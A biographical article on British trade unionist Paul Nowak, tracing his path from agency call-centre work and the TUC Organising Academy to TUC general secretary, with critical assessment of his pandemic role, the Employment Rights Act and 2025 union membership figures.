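# Paul Nowak: trade union career and leadership of the TUC

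## From agency work to running the TUC's organising, 1989 to 2013

Paul Nowak (born 1972) is a British trade unionist and the general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, or TUC, the federation whose member unions represent most unionised workers in England and Wales. He succeeded Frances O'Grady at the end of December 2022, after more than twenty years on the TUC's staff. Before working for unions, he worked in a supermarket, a hotel and two call centres. He has since spent much of his career on organising, which means recruiting workers and training them to run their own union and bargain in their own workplace.

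### How the TUC works

In 2026 the TUC has 47 member unions, known as affiliates, with about 5.3 million members between them. Workers join a union rather than the TUC itself, and the union pays the TUC a fee for each member. Under the TUC's rules (TUC, 2022), each affiliate sends roughly one delegate per 5,000 members to Congress, the annual September meeting that sets TUC policy. If delegates challenge a show of hands, the unions vote by card, with one vote for every 1,000 members, so the biggest unions have most of the say when a decision is close.

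A General Council of union representatives governs the TUC between Congresses. It has 56 members and meets every two months, according to the TUC's guide to its structure. Large unions get a seat for every 200,000 members or part of that number, medium-sized unions get one each, and small unions elect seven council members between them. The rules reserve further seats for groups such as women, black and disabled members.

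Congress elects the general secretary, who sits on the General Council and can stay in the job until retirement at 65, as long as the council and Congress are satisfied with the work. The general secretary speaks for the unions in public, lobbies ministers and employers, and tries to keep affiliates working together.

The general secretary cannot call a strike or order anyone back to work. When a union is in dispute with an employer, the general secretary normally stays out while a negotiated settlement is still possible, unless the union asks for help. If the dispute threatens to involve other unions' members, the general secretary can call the union in, offer advice, and report the union to the General Council if it rejects that advice. The TUC has more authority over disputes between unions. The general secretary can refer these to a Disputes Committee, whose ruling binds both sides, and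 the General Council can suspend a union that defies it.

Nowak described the same limits in LabourList's *A united trade union movement is a force to be reckoned with* (2022), an interview given midway through that winter's strikes. "We don't hand down directives on high from Congress," he said. Union members decided whether to strike, and the TUC's role was to hold meetings where unions in separate disputes could avoid undermining one another.

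### Temporary jobs and a mass dismissal

Nowak grew up in Bebington on the Wirral, across the Mersey from Liverpool. He joined a union at 17, in 1989 or 1990, while working part-time at an Asda supermarket. According to *Paul Nowak*, a New Statesman interview (Cunliffe, 2025), he was also the store's health and safety rep and, by 19, vice-president of the Wirral Trades Union Council, a local body that links branches of different unions. He took a degree in urban studies at Liverpool John Moores University and worked for a time as a hotel night porter. Then an employment agency placed him in a Liverpool call centre, working on a contract for the telephone company BT.

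The agency staff there discovered that they earned significantly less than the BT employees beside them. This was legal because agency workers in Britain did not gain a right to equal treatment until October 2011. Nowak became active in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and helped sign up dozens of colleagues. When he was 22, managers called him and about 80 others into an office and told them they would no longer work there. Nowak called it "union-busting, pure and simple" in a profile that the TUC published for his first Congress as leader.

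Nowak inferred that the motive was retaliation. He told LabourList the workers were informed that they were no longer required because the contract had changed. The order of events fits retaliation, but a real change of contract would have looked much the same to the workers. These accounts all come from Nowak, more than 25 years after the event, and none names the agency or includes a reply from it or from BT.

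Nowak told Cunliffe that the episode was among the "most defining experiences" of his career and "a tough lesson", because an organising drive puts other people's livelihoods at risk. Afterwards he saw a choice between keeping his head down and trying to change how such workers were treated.

In the late 1990s he moved to another call centre, Cheshire County Council's bus information line, again on a temporary contract. He was also a rep and activist in the GMB and UNISON, presumably at Asda and the council respectively. When the TUC announced in 2022 that he would be its next leader, he said he had never had a permanent contract before he became a union official.

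### The Organising Academy

Nowak left temporary work through the Organising Academy, a TUC training scheme for union organisers that O'Grady had championed. It opened in January 1998, by which time union membership had fallen every year since 1979. The share of workers in a union had dropped from a peak of about 56% to about 32%, according to *The TUC proposes an Organising Academy* (1997), a briefing from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life.

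Eurofound attributes the decline mainly to who did the recruiting. Shop stewards, the elected workplace reps, were the best recruiters, but they recruited where they worked, and those workplaces already had a union. Paid officials could recruit elsewhere, but unions had cut their numbers and existing members took up nearly all their time. Meanwhile, jobs were growing in private services, where neither group reached many people. The unions had already tried selling membership as a package of financial services, and the TUC had run joint recruitment drives in London's Docklands and at Trafford Park in Manchester, but neither approach stopped the decline.

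The TUC modelled its Academy on schemes that its American and Australian counterparts had set up in 1989 and 1994 to train young, specialist organisers. Early evidence suggested that these organisers brought in enough new subscriptions to cover their own wages. In a long-standing union argument, the Academy favoured the "organising" model over the "servicing" model, in which members pay a subscription and an official sorts out any problems. In the organising model, members learn to deal with problems together, and the organiser's job is to find the issue that will get them started.

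Training took 12 months. A union sponsored each trainee and shared the cost with the TUC. Trainees alternated between short residential courses and live campaigns, with an experienced organiser as coach. The plan was for 15 to 20 trainees in the first year. Times Higher Education reported in 1998 that 17 unions had sponsored 36.

Nowak was one of them. Director Magazine's *Union-city Blue* gives his age on entry as 25 and the TUC gives it as 26. Both may be right, since he had a birthday in May 1998. His fellow trainees included Sharon Graham, later general secretary of Unite; Roz Foyer, later general secretary of the separate Scottish TUC; and Rachael Maskell, later a Labour MP. He has called them a "class of troublemakers". He was placed as an organiser in the South West of England with BIFU, a banking and finance union that is now part of Unite. The TUC's biographies record the post but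 none of the campaigns he worked on.

*The impact of the Organising Academy on the union movement*, by the academics Holgate and Simms (2008), is the fullest assessment of how well the scheme worked. They sent questionnaires to 191 former and current trainees, received 134 replies, and interviewed a quarter of the graduates and 21 senior union figures. By then 240 people had finished the course. About 71% of graduates still worked for unions. Women made up 54% of the intake, in a profession that had long promoted middle-aged men, but only 5% of trainees were black.

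Most trainees (89%) said the course had made them better at spotting issues to organise around, but only 25% said the same about dealing with employers. Some 64% wanted more on negotiating union recognition, the step at which an employer agrees to bargain. That gap mattered because many unions kept organisers away from casework and bargaining. One interviewee complained of building trust with workers and then having to "call for the guy with the Mondeo" when somebody had a problem. Organisers also earned less than other officials, and many gave up organising to get promoted.

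The Academy's influence spread. The Transport and General Workers' Union, another forerunner of Unite, trained more than 100 organisers of its own under a national officer who had been in the 1998 intake. The shopworkers' union Usdaw set up an in-house academy, and its membership rose from 310,000 to 340,000 in four years. The GMB instead made organising part of every official's job, because it worried that everyone else would leave the work to specialists.

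None of this turned national union membership around. Holgate and Simms cite a TUC estimate that, at the growth rate of the time, unions would need more than 200 years to return to their membership of the late 1970s. The two researchers were blunter in Eurofound's *TUC’s organising academy celebrates 10th birthday* (2008), judging that the scheme had yet to produce the broad renewal its founders had hoped for. It is hard to see how 240 graduates among some 3,000 full-time officials could have produced it. The critical findings are more persuasive than the favourable ones because the TUC published the 2008 pamphlet and much of the evidence comes from trainees rating their own course.

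### From the North West to head of department

Nowak went from the Academy to the TUC itself, and held four posts there before 2013.

| Dates | Post | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 or 2000 | Policy and campaigns role, North West | Regional policy and campaign work |
| April 2000 to 2002 | Regional secretary, Northern TUC | The TUC's work across the North East and Cumbria |
| 2002 to 2009 | National organiser | Organising and recruitment, including the Academy |
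| July 2009 to February 2013 | Head of the Organisation and Services Department | Regions, public services, organising, health and safety, young workers, relations between unions, and the running of Congress |

Most of these dates come from a press release that the TUC (2013) issued on his next promotion, to assistant general secretary. The date he joined the TUC's staff is less certain. The TUC's current biography gives 2000, but according to its earlier profile, O'Grady gave him the North West job after a year in the Academy, which points to 1999. Perhaps the biography counts from April 2000, his first appointment with a firm date. He held the northern job for at most two years and three months, since his successor, Kevin Rowan, took over in July 2002, according to a later TUC (2013) release. Nowak had left the bus information call centre only about four years before that.

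As national organiser, Nowak was in charge of developing the Academy, the scheme that had trained him. He was responsible for it during roughly half of the decade that Holgate and Simms assessed, so he shares in both the credit and the criticism. Some of the remedies they describe also date from his time. The TUC added an advanced course, which covered some of the missing negotiating skills, and short courses on which ordinary union officials filled almost 1,000 places. It was also preparing an Activist Academy for unpaid workplace reps, whom the original scheme had largely left out.

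Nowak also worked on migration. After Poland and seven other countries joined the EU in 2004, employers could lawfully bring in Polish agency workers and pay them less than existing staff. Nowak told Cunliffe that British workers had reason to worry about being undercut, but that the rules were at fault, not the migrants. He brought over two organisers from Polish unions to help British unions recruit the new arrivals. As in the call centre, two groups were doing the same job on different pay, and he proposed the same answer.

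As head of department from 2009, he worked with unions to defend public sector pensions and oppose government plans to vary public sector pay by region. In 2011 he joined the council of ACAS, the public body that conciliates in workplace disputes. The TUC said in a 2013 release that he had "helped lead" the regional pay campaign, but by 2022 it said he had led it. The 2013 release also lists Leading Change, a course for senior union officers, among his achievements as head of department, yet Holgate and Simms date the course to 2004, when he was still national organiser. Eighty-five senior figures had taken it by 2008.

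Nowak later assessed what this organising had achieved in an academic journal. *The past and future of trade unionism* (Nowak, 2015) divides the half-century from 1964 into growth until the late 1970s, assault until the mid-1990s, and relative stability since. He blames the collapse in the middle period on two recessions that emptied the unionised industries, hostile laws, and a culture that had turned against collective action. He credits the later stability to the more systematic recruitment that began in the late 1990s, together with a friendlier Labour government and a new legal right to union recognition. Agency work, zero-hours contracts and bogus self-employment worked against the unions in those years, because insecure workers are harder to organise.

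He called the result "resilience if not resurgence". Even that is generous, since by his own figures membership of TUC unions fell from 6.9 million in 1995 to 5.8 million in 2014 while the workforce grew. The case for organising must be that membership would otherwise have fallen further. That is plausible but hard to test, because the recruitment drive, the change of government and the new recognition law all came within a few years of each other. Nowak thought a revival was possible but did not claim that organising alone would be enough. He wrote that the TUC still had to turn successful public campaigns into new members.

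## Senior TUC posts and selection as general secretary, 2013 to 2022

Nowak published that assessment while he was assistant general secretary. The TUC had created this post two years earlier in place of the more senior post of deputy general secretary.

### A new post in place of the deputy's

Frances O'Grady had been deputy general secretary for almost ten years when she succeeded Brendan Barber as general secretary at the end of 2012, leaving the deputy's job vacant. Deputies customarily went on to lead the TUC. Barber had been deputy from 1993, according to Eurofound's *TUC elects new leader* (2003). When O'Grady became deputy in 2003, The Independent reported that she could expect to lead the TUC eventually under "Buggins' turn", the British term for promoting whoever is next in line.

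The TUC at first planned to fill the vacancy and advertised for a deputy with a university degree, according to a Guardian report summarised in Recruiter's *'Graduates only' job spec causes degree of angst at TUC* (2012). Affiliated unions worried that this could produce someone with no first-hand experience of disputes and workplace problems, and a source told the Guardian that it had "ruffled a lot of feathers". The TUC removed the requirement, then decided to have an assistant general secretary instead of a deputy.

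The TUC's *Congress 2013 General Council Report* (2013) confirms that the Executive Committee, a smaller group drawn from the General Council, replaced the deputy's post with that of a second assistant general secretary in December 2012. It gives no reason and does not mention a degree. The post was abolished after a dispute about degrees, but even Recruiter's summary does not say that the dispute was the cause. Another possible motive was to leave the succession open by having two assistants of equal rank.

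Nowak had a degree and had been a workplace rep, so he would have suited either side of the argument. The committee drew up a shortlist, held interviews at its February meeting and chose him in a ballot. He started on 13 February 2013, aged 40, joining O'Grady and the existing assistant general secretary, Kay Carberry, in a three-person senior team. He was responsible for Congress, the regional offices, relations between unions and several policy areas, much of which he had already run as a head of department.

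### Deputy general secretary

Carberry retired in February 2016, and the Executive Committee decided not to replace her. Instead the TUC made Nowak deputy general secretary so that he could formally stand in for O'Grady, according to its *Congress 2016 General Council Report* (2016). The report mentions no shortlist or ballot this time. The TUC thus brought back a title it had dropped three years earlier and cut its top team from three people to two.

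As deputy, he led the TUC's work on public services, transport and industrial policy. He was also responsible for its organisation in Wales and the English regions, the annual Congress, union organising and relations between unions, according to BusinessGreen's *Paul Novak, TUC*. Little of this work appeared under his own name. The TUC credits him with helping unions and employers settle major disputes at Royal Mail and British Airways, but does not say when or on what terms.

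The 2016 report records some of his work around the time of the promotion. In December 2015 he was in Tokyo for talks with Rengo, the Japanese union federation, on the gender pay gap, insecure work and threats to the right to strike. Two months later he joined a delegation to Israel and the Palestinian territories that met Israeli and Palestinian union federations. The TUC had first tried to arrange a visit to Gaza. The TUC campaigned to stay in the EU in the June 2016 referendum, and he and O'Grady issued a joint response within hours of the result.

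Nowak had joined the ACAS council in 2011. While he was deputy general secretary, he was also a member of two government advisory groups, the Strategic Trade Advisory Group and the Green Jobs Taskforce, and a trustee of the T.U.U.T. Charitable Trust, according to a profile by the charity Business in the Community.

### Safe working in the pandemic

In March 2020 the TUC asked the government to set up a taskforce of ministers, employers and unions to plan its response to Covid-19. Nowak repeated the request to a committee of MPs on 17 March. The TUC wrote to the prime minister the same day and got no reply.

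Between April and June 2020, the TUC had 43 calls or meetings with ministers, up from 13 in the previous quarter, according to *Witness Statement of Kate Bell (the TUC)* (Bell, 2023). Bell, who ran the TUC's economic and employment rights work at the time, later gave evidence on its behalf to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. In her view, most of these calls and meetings served to inform unions of decisions, not to consult them.

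The talks on workplace safety began on 24 April, when the business secretary, Alok Sharma, held a call with Nowak and business organisations about how to write the guidance. Working groups for different kinds of workplace met from that weekend until 4 May. Nowak sat on the outdoor work group with officials from Unite, the GMB, UNISON and Prospect, while O'Grady sat on the group for factories and Bell on the one for offices.

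The TUC received the draft on the morning of Sunday 3 May and had 12 hours to respond. O'Grady replied that day. In the TUC's letter to Sharma, which the inquiry published in 2024, she complained that the draft seemed to disregard the unions' suggestions entirely. The government published the final version on 11 May.

| Issue | Draft of 3 May | Published on 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Unclear that the law already required them; no duty to publish them or agree them with unions | Employers to consult workers or unions, and to publish the results if possible; ministers expected this of firms with more than 50 employees |
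| Employers' duties | Employers "should consider" precautions | Firmer wording, still not binding |
| Social distancing | Routinely acceptable for jobs to break the two-metre rule | The main way to control risk, with few exceptions |
| Protective equipment | Section left blank | Section included, but "wholly inadequate" in the GMB's view |
| Vulnerable workers | Pregnant women apparently expected to work in unsafe conditions | More protection, but too little detail on disabled and ethnic minority workers, according to the GMB |
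| Enforcement | No commitment to increase it | Up to £14 million more for the safety regulator, announced alongside the guidance |

The descriptions of the draft come from the TUC, which was attacking it at the time. The final terms are easier to check. Alok Sharma's own website sets out his expectation about publishing risk assessments, and Parallel Parliament's *Monday 11th May 2020* (2020) records his statement to MPs about the money, which was equivalent to 10% of the budget of the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, and was available "if needed".

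Publication was probably the most useful gain, because workers and inspectors can hold an employer to a published assessment. But the TUC had wanted a legal duty on every employer and did not get one. The law firm Thompsons pointed out that the guidance remained non-statutory. Employers were supposed to take it into account when meeting their existing legal duties.

The TUC has described the outcome in two quite different ways. In *The government’s back to work plans still won’t make workplaces safe* (2020), it wrote that "Union pressure worked", but also listed what was still missing. Three years later, Bell told the inquiry that the published guidance had failed to address several key issues and was often weaker than agreements unions had already reached with employers. She said that when unions raised their concerns with the department's top civil servant on 19 May, officials had no interest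 in amending the guidance. The government published the next version in July without consulting unions.

In its May 2020 account, the TUC wanted to show workers that unions could get results, and in its 2023 account it wanted to show the inquiry that ministers had consulted badly. The changes made in those eight days match union demands closely enough to suggest that the pressure had some effect, although Sharma's department consulted about 250 businesses, unions and industry leaders. The TUC went further when it announced Nowak's selection in 2022, claiming that his work had ensured "millions of workers had a safer environment", but it gave no evidence of how many employers had followed the guidance.

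Nowak's contribution to this is also uncertain. The TUC said in the same announcement that he had led the union effort and negotiated the improvements. But O'Grady signed the letters to Sharma, and Bell told the inquiry that she and her team had been responsible for leading the TUC's dealings with Sharma's department. The accounts are compatible if Nowak coordinated the unions while Bell's team dealt with the officials. Bell's statement does not show who secured each change.

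### Who secured furlough

Nowak had a smaller part in the furlough scheme, under which the government paid part of the wages of staff whose employers had no work for them. The scheme covered 11.7 million jobs and cost £70 billion, according to the BBC's *Covid inquiry hears impact on firms and staff*.

The TUC called for wage subsidies on 11 March 2020. A week later it published detailed proposals, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, telephoned O'Grady. On 19 March TUC representatives met Treasury officials to negotiate details, then joined three business organisations in a meeting with Sunak. He rang O'Grady again on 20 March to explain the main principles of the scheme, and announced it later that day. The TUC's *Trades Union Congress Written Submissions for M9 Prelim Hearing* (2024) gives the same sequence for the last three days.

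O'Grady therefore dealt with the chancellor. Bell worked on the detail, and the TUC later said that she had led "vital meetings with ministers and civil servants". It said only that Nowak "supported" O'Grady. His most visible contribution was appearing before MPs three days before the announcement. The division of labour continued after the scheme began. On 24 April, the day of Sharma's call with Nowak about safe working, O'Grady wrote to Sunak about the future of furlough. The inquiry published her letter in 2025.

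In October 2022 Nowak told Congress that without O'Grady's work "there would have been no furlough scheme". That is hard to establish. The TUC asked for wage subsidies early and Sunak clearly consulted it, but he was also consulting employers' groups, and the Treasury might have introduced a similar scheme without either. Bell makes the more modest claim that furlough was the one subject on which the government's engagement with unions seemed meaningful.

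Nowak led the TUC's campaigns for government support for the arts, aviation and transport. In June 2020 he discussed the cultural industries with the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden. He gave evidence to MPs three more times by September 2021, once on Covid safety at work.

### An unopposed selection

In April 2022 O'Grady announced that she would leave at the end of the year, after almost a decade in charge, as Personnel Today's *Frances O’Grady to leave the TUC* reported. Affiliated unions could then nominate candidates to succeed her, and on 12 July the TUC announced that Nowak was the only nominee. He would become general secretary designate at Congress in September and take over in January.

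LabourList's *Paul Nowak elected to succeed Frances O'Grady as TUC general secretary* (2022) uses "elected" for a selection in which Nowak had no rival. The TUC's 2013 report likewise describes O'Grady as having been elected "as the sole nominee". Her unopposed nomination had been announced almost exactly ten years before his (TUC, 2012). Congress formally elects the general secretary, but it had no choice to make with only one nominee, and the 5.5 million members of affiliated unions had no individual vote.

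An unopposed nomination is little guide to how much support a candidate has. Unions may have agreed that Nowak was the best person for the job, or they may have seen no point in challenging a sitting deputy. Barber, O'Grady and Nowak all moved up from deputy general secretary. If the old custom of promoting the deputy still held, the decisive step was Nowak's promotion to that post in 2016. He last visibly competed for a job in the 2013 ballot.

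In September 2023 the Communication Workers Union, which Nowak had joined as a call centre worker, proposed that the TUC elect its general secretary and deputy for five-year terms. The union's leader, Dave Ward, argued that reform was needed because only 22% of workers were in a union. Congress rejected the motion, according to *TUC votes down CWU motion on reform and regular leadership elections* (2023).

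### Growth first

The TUC postponed its September 2022 Congress after the death of Queen Elizabeth II, and delegates met in Brighton in October instead. Nowak addressed them on 19 October as general secretary designate. Jarvis (2022), on the news site Left Foot Forward, quotes him as promising to focus on "one thing above anything else": "growing, diversifying, strengthening our movement", with more members, more workplace reps and a wider range of people among them.

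In his July statement, Nowak listed union growth last, after resisting attacks on workers' rights and making workers' voices heard. In October he put it first, arguing that only a stronger movement could win disputes, influence government, defeat hostile laws and bring about political change. This echoed the call for new members in his 2015 article. Jarvis reports no membership target and no date for judging progress.

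He might have put growth first because the TUC's affiliates were losing members. By the TUC's own figures, they had almost 5.98 million in its 2013 report, 5.77 million in its 2016 report and about 5.5 million when he was selected. Yet in July he had praised O'Grady for "overseeing an increase in union membership during her tenure". Affiliates' membership was lower at the end of her time in office than at the start, so he may have been thinking of the official count for all unions, which rose for several years in the late 2010s.

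On 6 December the TUC appointed Bell as assistant general secretary (TUC, 2022). The general secretary would have an assistant but no deputy, as in 2013.

Sources differ on when Nowak took over. Some give 29 December 2022, the day O'Grady left office, while the TUC and Bell give January 2023, the official start that the TUC had announced the previous July. The TUC's 2013 report likewise gives both December 2012 and January 2013 for O'Grady's own start. Both times, the outgoing leader left in the last days of December and the successor's term officially began in the new year. On either date, Nowak took over during that winter's strikes.

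## What he has campaigned for as general secretary

When Nowak took over, rail workers, nurses, ambulance crews and civil servants were all in dispute over pay. On 4 January 2023, during a 48-hour rail strike that had closed about half of Britain's lines, he wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to ask for an urgent meeting.

### The strikes and the minimum service levels law

In his letter to Sunak, reported in Alliance News' *New TUC Boss to PM Sunak* (2023), Nowak argued that ministers could not solve staff shortages without discussing pay. He wrote that one in three public service workers was considering leaving or already taking steps to leave. He reminded Sunak that unions had worked with him on furlough, and pointed to the three-year NHS pay deal that ministers, employers and unions had negotiated in 2018. The government held that independent pay review bodies should settle public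 sector pay, and that raising pay to match inflation would prolong inflation.

Talks on pay followed, but between individual departments and unions. In March 2023 ministers offered most NHS staff in England a 5% rise plus a one-off payment, and the health unions collectively accepted in May, although members of Unite and the Royal College of Nursing had voted against. Teachers in England settled that July, but train drivers did not settle until after Labour won the 2024 election. The health deal came about much as Nowak had proposed, though the strikes probably contributed more than his letter, and he had no power to settle any of these disputes himself.

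In an article for the TUC on taking office, he blamed the strikes solely on the Conservatives' failure to get wages growing. That explanation leaves out the surge in energy prices, which had pushed inflation above 11% in October 2022. He also promised to lead opposition to any further limits on the right to strike, and soon had to when the government introduced the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Bill on 10 January.

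The law let ministers set a minimum level of service for strike days in sectors such as rail, health and education. An employer could then issue a "work notice" naming the staff who had to come in. Anyone who ignored it could lose protection from dismissal, and a union that failed to take reasonable steps to make its members comply could be liable for damages. Ministers argued that the public needed ambulances and trains during strikes and that other European countries had similar rules.

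Parliament passed the law in July 2023. The TUC complained to the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, and in December held its first special Congress for more than 40 years, where unions agreed to resist work notices. The law faced its first real test in January 2024, when the train operator LNER prepared to use it against the drivers' union ASLEF. The union announced five extra days of strikes, and LNER dropped its plan. Labour had promised to repeal the law, and the repeal took effect on 18 December 2025. The TUC's campaign kept unions united against the law, but ASLEF's strike threat and the change of government did more to defeat it.

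### The Employment Rights Act

The Act that repealed the strike law also contains most of what Nowak has won from Labour. In his January 2023 article he had called for pay agreements covering whole industries, a £15 minimum wage and a ban on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. Labour's plan for the 2024 election, *Make Work Pay*, partly met each demand and also promised new rights from the first day in a job.

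The government introduced the Employment Rights Bill in October 2024. The TUC briefed MPs and peers and coordinated the unions' responses to consultations. According to the TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026), Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and independent peers repeatedly delayed the bill in the House of Lords, and it became law only in December 2025.

| Issue | Labour's promise | What the Act does | Start |
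|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal | Protection from day one | Protection after six months instead of two years; no cap on compensation | January 2027 |
| Sick pay | From day one, including for the lowest paid | Statutory sick pay from the first day of absence, with no minimum earnings | April 2026 |
| Paternity and parental leave | From day one | As promised | April 2026 |
| Zero-hours contracts | A ban on "exploitative" ones | A right to an offer of guaranteed hours, reflecting hours regularly worked | 2027 |
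| Union recognition | A simpler process | A simple majority in a ballot is enough, whatever the turnout | April 2026 |
| Union access to workplaces | A new right | Access agreements, with fines for employers that breach them | October 2026 |

The biggest concession was on unfair dismissal. An employee who has served the qualifying period can take an employer to a tribunal for dismissing them without a good reason or a fair process. The Institute of Directors, an employers' group, had proposed a six-month wait. Nowak told the institute's Director Magazine that this would not be a fair compromise. He said employers could already fairly dismiss a new recruit for stealing or failing to turn up, so the question was whether they should be free to dismiss people unfairly in their first six months. But he expected the government to settle on a proportionate probation period.

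In November 2025, after talks with employers' groups and unions, the government adopted the six-month threshold to get the bill through the Lords. It also agreed to abolish the cap on compensation, which was the lower of a year's pay and about £118,000. Nowak did not contest the threshold further, saying the priority was to get the remaining rights into law so that measures such as day-one sick pay could start in April.

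Sharon Graham of Unite, who had trained alongside him in 1998, was much more critical. In 2024 she complained that the original bill left loopholes on zero-hours contracts and on "fire and rehire", dismissing staff and taking them back on worse terms. After the November concession she argued that repeated retreats had hollowed out the bill. She was right that Labour had broken a manifesto promise, and this hurts people in their first months of a job, including many temporary workers. Nowak argued that holding out could have delayed everything else, which is compatible with her criticism. Employees with between six months and two years' service still gain a great deal.

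The TUC got mixed results on union access too. It asked for weekly visits, fines large enough to deter hostile employers, and no exemption for small firms. The government accepted weekly visits as a model term and set a maximum fine of £500,000, but exempted most employers with fewer than 21 workers. Unions are already weak in workplaces with fewer than 50 staff, where 15.2% of employees are members, compared with 28.1% in larger ones.

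The Act also undid much of the Trade Union Act 2016. The Certification Officer, which regulates unions, can no longer charge them a levy or investigate most breaches without a complaint from a member (Certification Officer, 2026). New members once again contribute to a union's political fund unless they opt out. This also matters to Labour, because unions' donations to the party come from these funds.

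Employers' groups told Director Magazine that the new rights would add red tape just as firms were paying higher National Insurance and minimum wages. They predicted that companies would create fewer jobs and take fewer risks in hiring, which would lower living standards. Nowak replied that Britain had tested light regulation "to destruction" and that the result was low pay, poor productivity and too little training. He said UK employers spend about half the EU average on skills. He cited TUC research forecasting that the economy would gain £13 billion a year because lower absence and better morale would raise productivity.

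That forecast came from a campaigner for the bill, and the warnings came from its opponents. The government initially estimated that the bill would cost employers up to about £5 billion a year, much of which would go to workers. It is too early to say who was right about jobs, because the main dismissal and zero-hours measures have yet to start. Their effects will also be hard to separate from those of the tax and wage increases that employers complained about at the same time.

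The demands Nowak made in 2023 have been only partly met. The government is setting up a body to negotiate pay in adult social care, which would lead to the first of the industry-wide agreements he wanted. The main minimum wage rate is £12.71 an hour, well short of the £15 he called for. In September 2026 he was still asking the government to "end" zero-hours contracts "once and for all" (Green, 2026, *TUC to call for Burnham to 'face down vested interests'*). Labour has not yet legislated on employment status, which determines whether people who work through apps get these rights.

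### The record rise in membership

Nowak made union growth his first priority before he took office. In his speech *TUC Congress 2026* (Nowak, 2026), he told delegates on 14 September that membership had risen by 192,000, "the biggest increase since records began".

The number is correct. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) estimates that 6.6 million employees were union members in late 2025, 192,000 more than a year earlier. But the record is narrower than he made it sound, because it applies to a survey series that began in 1995, according to the TUC's *A record-breaking rise in trade union membership*. Official figures go back to 1892 and show that membership grew by more than a million in 1919 alone.

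The word "record" also makes the rise sound more certain than it is. The estimate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which has struggled to get enough responses, and the department advises caution about short-term changes. The department puts the standard error, a measure of how far a sample typically falls from the truth, at around 0.3 percentage points for the share of employees in unions. That makes the standard error of a change between two years roughly 0.4 points. The share rose by 0.4 points, from 22.0% to 22.4%, so sampling error could account for the whole rise.

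Men made up 153,000 of the 192,000 new members, yet the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2024* (2025) had shown male membership falling by 172,000 the year before. It seems more likely that the 2024 sample contained too few male union members than that so many men left and came back.

Some of the increase also reflects a larger workforce. The number of employees grew by about 365,000 in 2025, which would have added some 80,000 members even if the share had stayed at 22.0%.

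| Final quarter | Employees in a union | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.25 million | 22.3% |
| 2023 | about 6.4 million | 22.4% |
| 2024 | 6.4 million | 22.0% |
| 2025 | 6.6 million | 22.4% |

These figures are as first published, starting with the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade Union Membership, UK 1995-2022* (2023), whose survey period ended as Nowak took over. Union membership has since grown by roughly 300,000, while the share of employees in a union has barely changed. In 1995 that share was 32.4%.

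The TUC's affiliates, meanwhile, had about 5.3 million members in both 2023 and 2026. This total excludes unions outside the TUC, such as the Royal College of Nursing and the British Medical Association, and some of the growth may have been in those unions. The total comes from each affiliate's report of its membership on 1 January, whereas the survey asks employees whether they belong to a union or staff association. The TUC had 48 affiliates in 2025 and 47 in 2026, and rounding could hide a change of nearly 100,000 members. Its 2026 report describes the same membership as "nearly five and a half million".

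So the two totals do not contradict each other, but there is no sign of a record year in the affiliates' figures or in the returns that unions send to the Certification Officer. The membership recorded in those returns fell from 6.7 million to 5.4 million in 2024-25, mainly because Unite did not file one.

The TUC credits organising by unions and reps for the rise. The new law can have had little effect on it, because the survey covered October to December 2025 and the Act passed on 18 December. If easier recognition and access help unions recruit, the effect will appear in later figures.

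### Tax, public services and Europe

Much of Nowak's Congress speech was about who should pay for better public services and lower bills. He said Britain's four biggest banks were making more than £1 billion a week and that the government should tax them to cut energy costs. He said Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan, was claiming that banks could not afford to pay more, and replied that working people had bailed them out in 2008. He also wants higher taxes on wealth, and noted that the number of billionaires in Britain had doubled since 2010.

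He accused the Conservatives of having "slashed taxes for the banks" when interest rates rose. They cut a surcharge on bank profits from 8% to 3% in April 2023 but raised corporation tax from 19% to 25% at the same time, so the combined rate rose from 27% to 28%. His point about the bailout is an argument about fairness and does not settle whether banks would lend or invest less in Britain if they paid more tax.

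Nowak opened the speech with outsourced workers he had met at Chase Farm, an NHS hospital in London. He said contractors passed staff from one company to another on insecure contracts with poor sick pay and pensions. He wants the government to keep its promise of the biggest ever wave of insourcing, which means bringing such work back under public employers. To show that this could be done, he cited a June 2026 announcement that 2,000 Whitehall staff would become civil servants, and credited the civil service union PCS. The TUC had supported a UNISON campaign that stopped the transfer of 1,700 NHS staff in the South West to a subsidiary company.

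These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of outsourced workers he spoke of. The World Socialist Web Site's *Trades Union Congress uses “Burnham bounce” to fall into line* (2026) puts the value of contracts for cleaning, catering and security at £6.6 billion, up from £3.5 billion when Labour came to power. Delegates wanted to go further, and on the day he spoke they passed motions for mass insourcing and public ownership of utilities (Jarvis, 2026, *TUC issues call for radical shift in British economic policy*). Nowak himself called for water companies to return to public ownership.

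PoliticsHome's *TUC Head Urges Government To Reject Choice* (2026) reported that Nowak urged ministers to "reject the right-wing argument" that they must choose between military spending and public services. This position suits a federation that represents both arms workers and hospital staff, and he counts defence among the industries that need good, unionised jobs. It also makes his case for new taxes more important, because without them the government would have to borrow more or cut something else.

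Nowak wants the closest possible relationship with the EU, and in December 2025 he urged the prime minister, Keir Starmer, not to rule out a customs union. Labour's 2024 manifesto had ruled one out. A customs union would remove tariffs and many customs checks on trade with the EU, but Britain would have to apply the EU's tariffs to imports from elsewhere and would lose much of its freedom to make its own trade deals.

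He had quicker success on training. On 28 September 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, restored the Union Learning Fund, which had paid for unions to help workers into courses until the Conservatives scrapped it. The TUC (2026) said that the government would raise funding to the level it would have reached if the fund had never closed, and that independent analysis had found the scheme more than paid for itself. The TUC had a stake in the decision because it had managed the original fund.

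### Employers, ministers and the Bank of England

Nowak calls himself a "consensus builder". He told Director Magazine that most employers want to do right by their staff, and that unions have an interest in profitable companies because their members need good jobs. The TUC sits with employers' groups on the government's Industrial Strategy Council. Nowak has lobbied alongside employers for nuclear power and help for carmakers, and has offered to do the same on industrial energy prices. He planned to be harsher in Brighton about opponents of the new employment rights, who had included the Institute of Directors, the publisher of Director Magazine. He planned to tell the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ignore them because "they only care about themselves and their bottom line".

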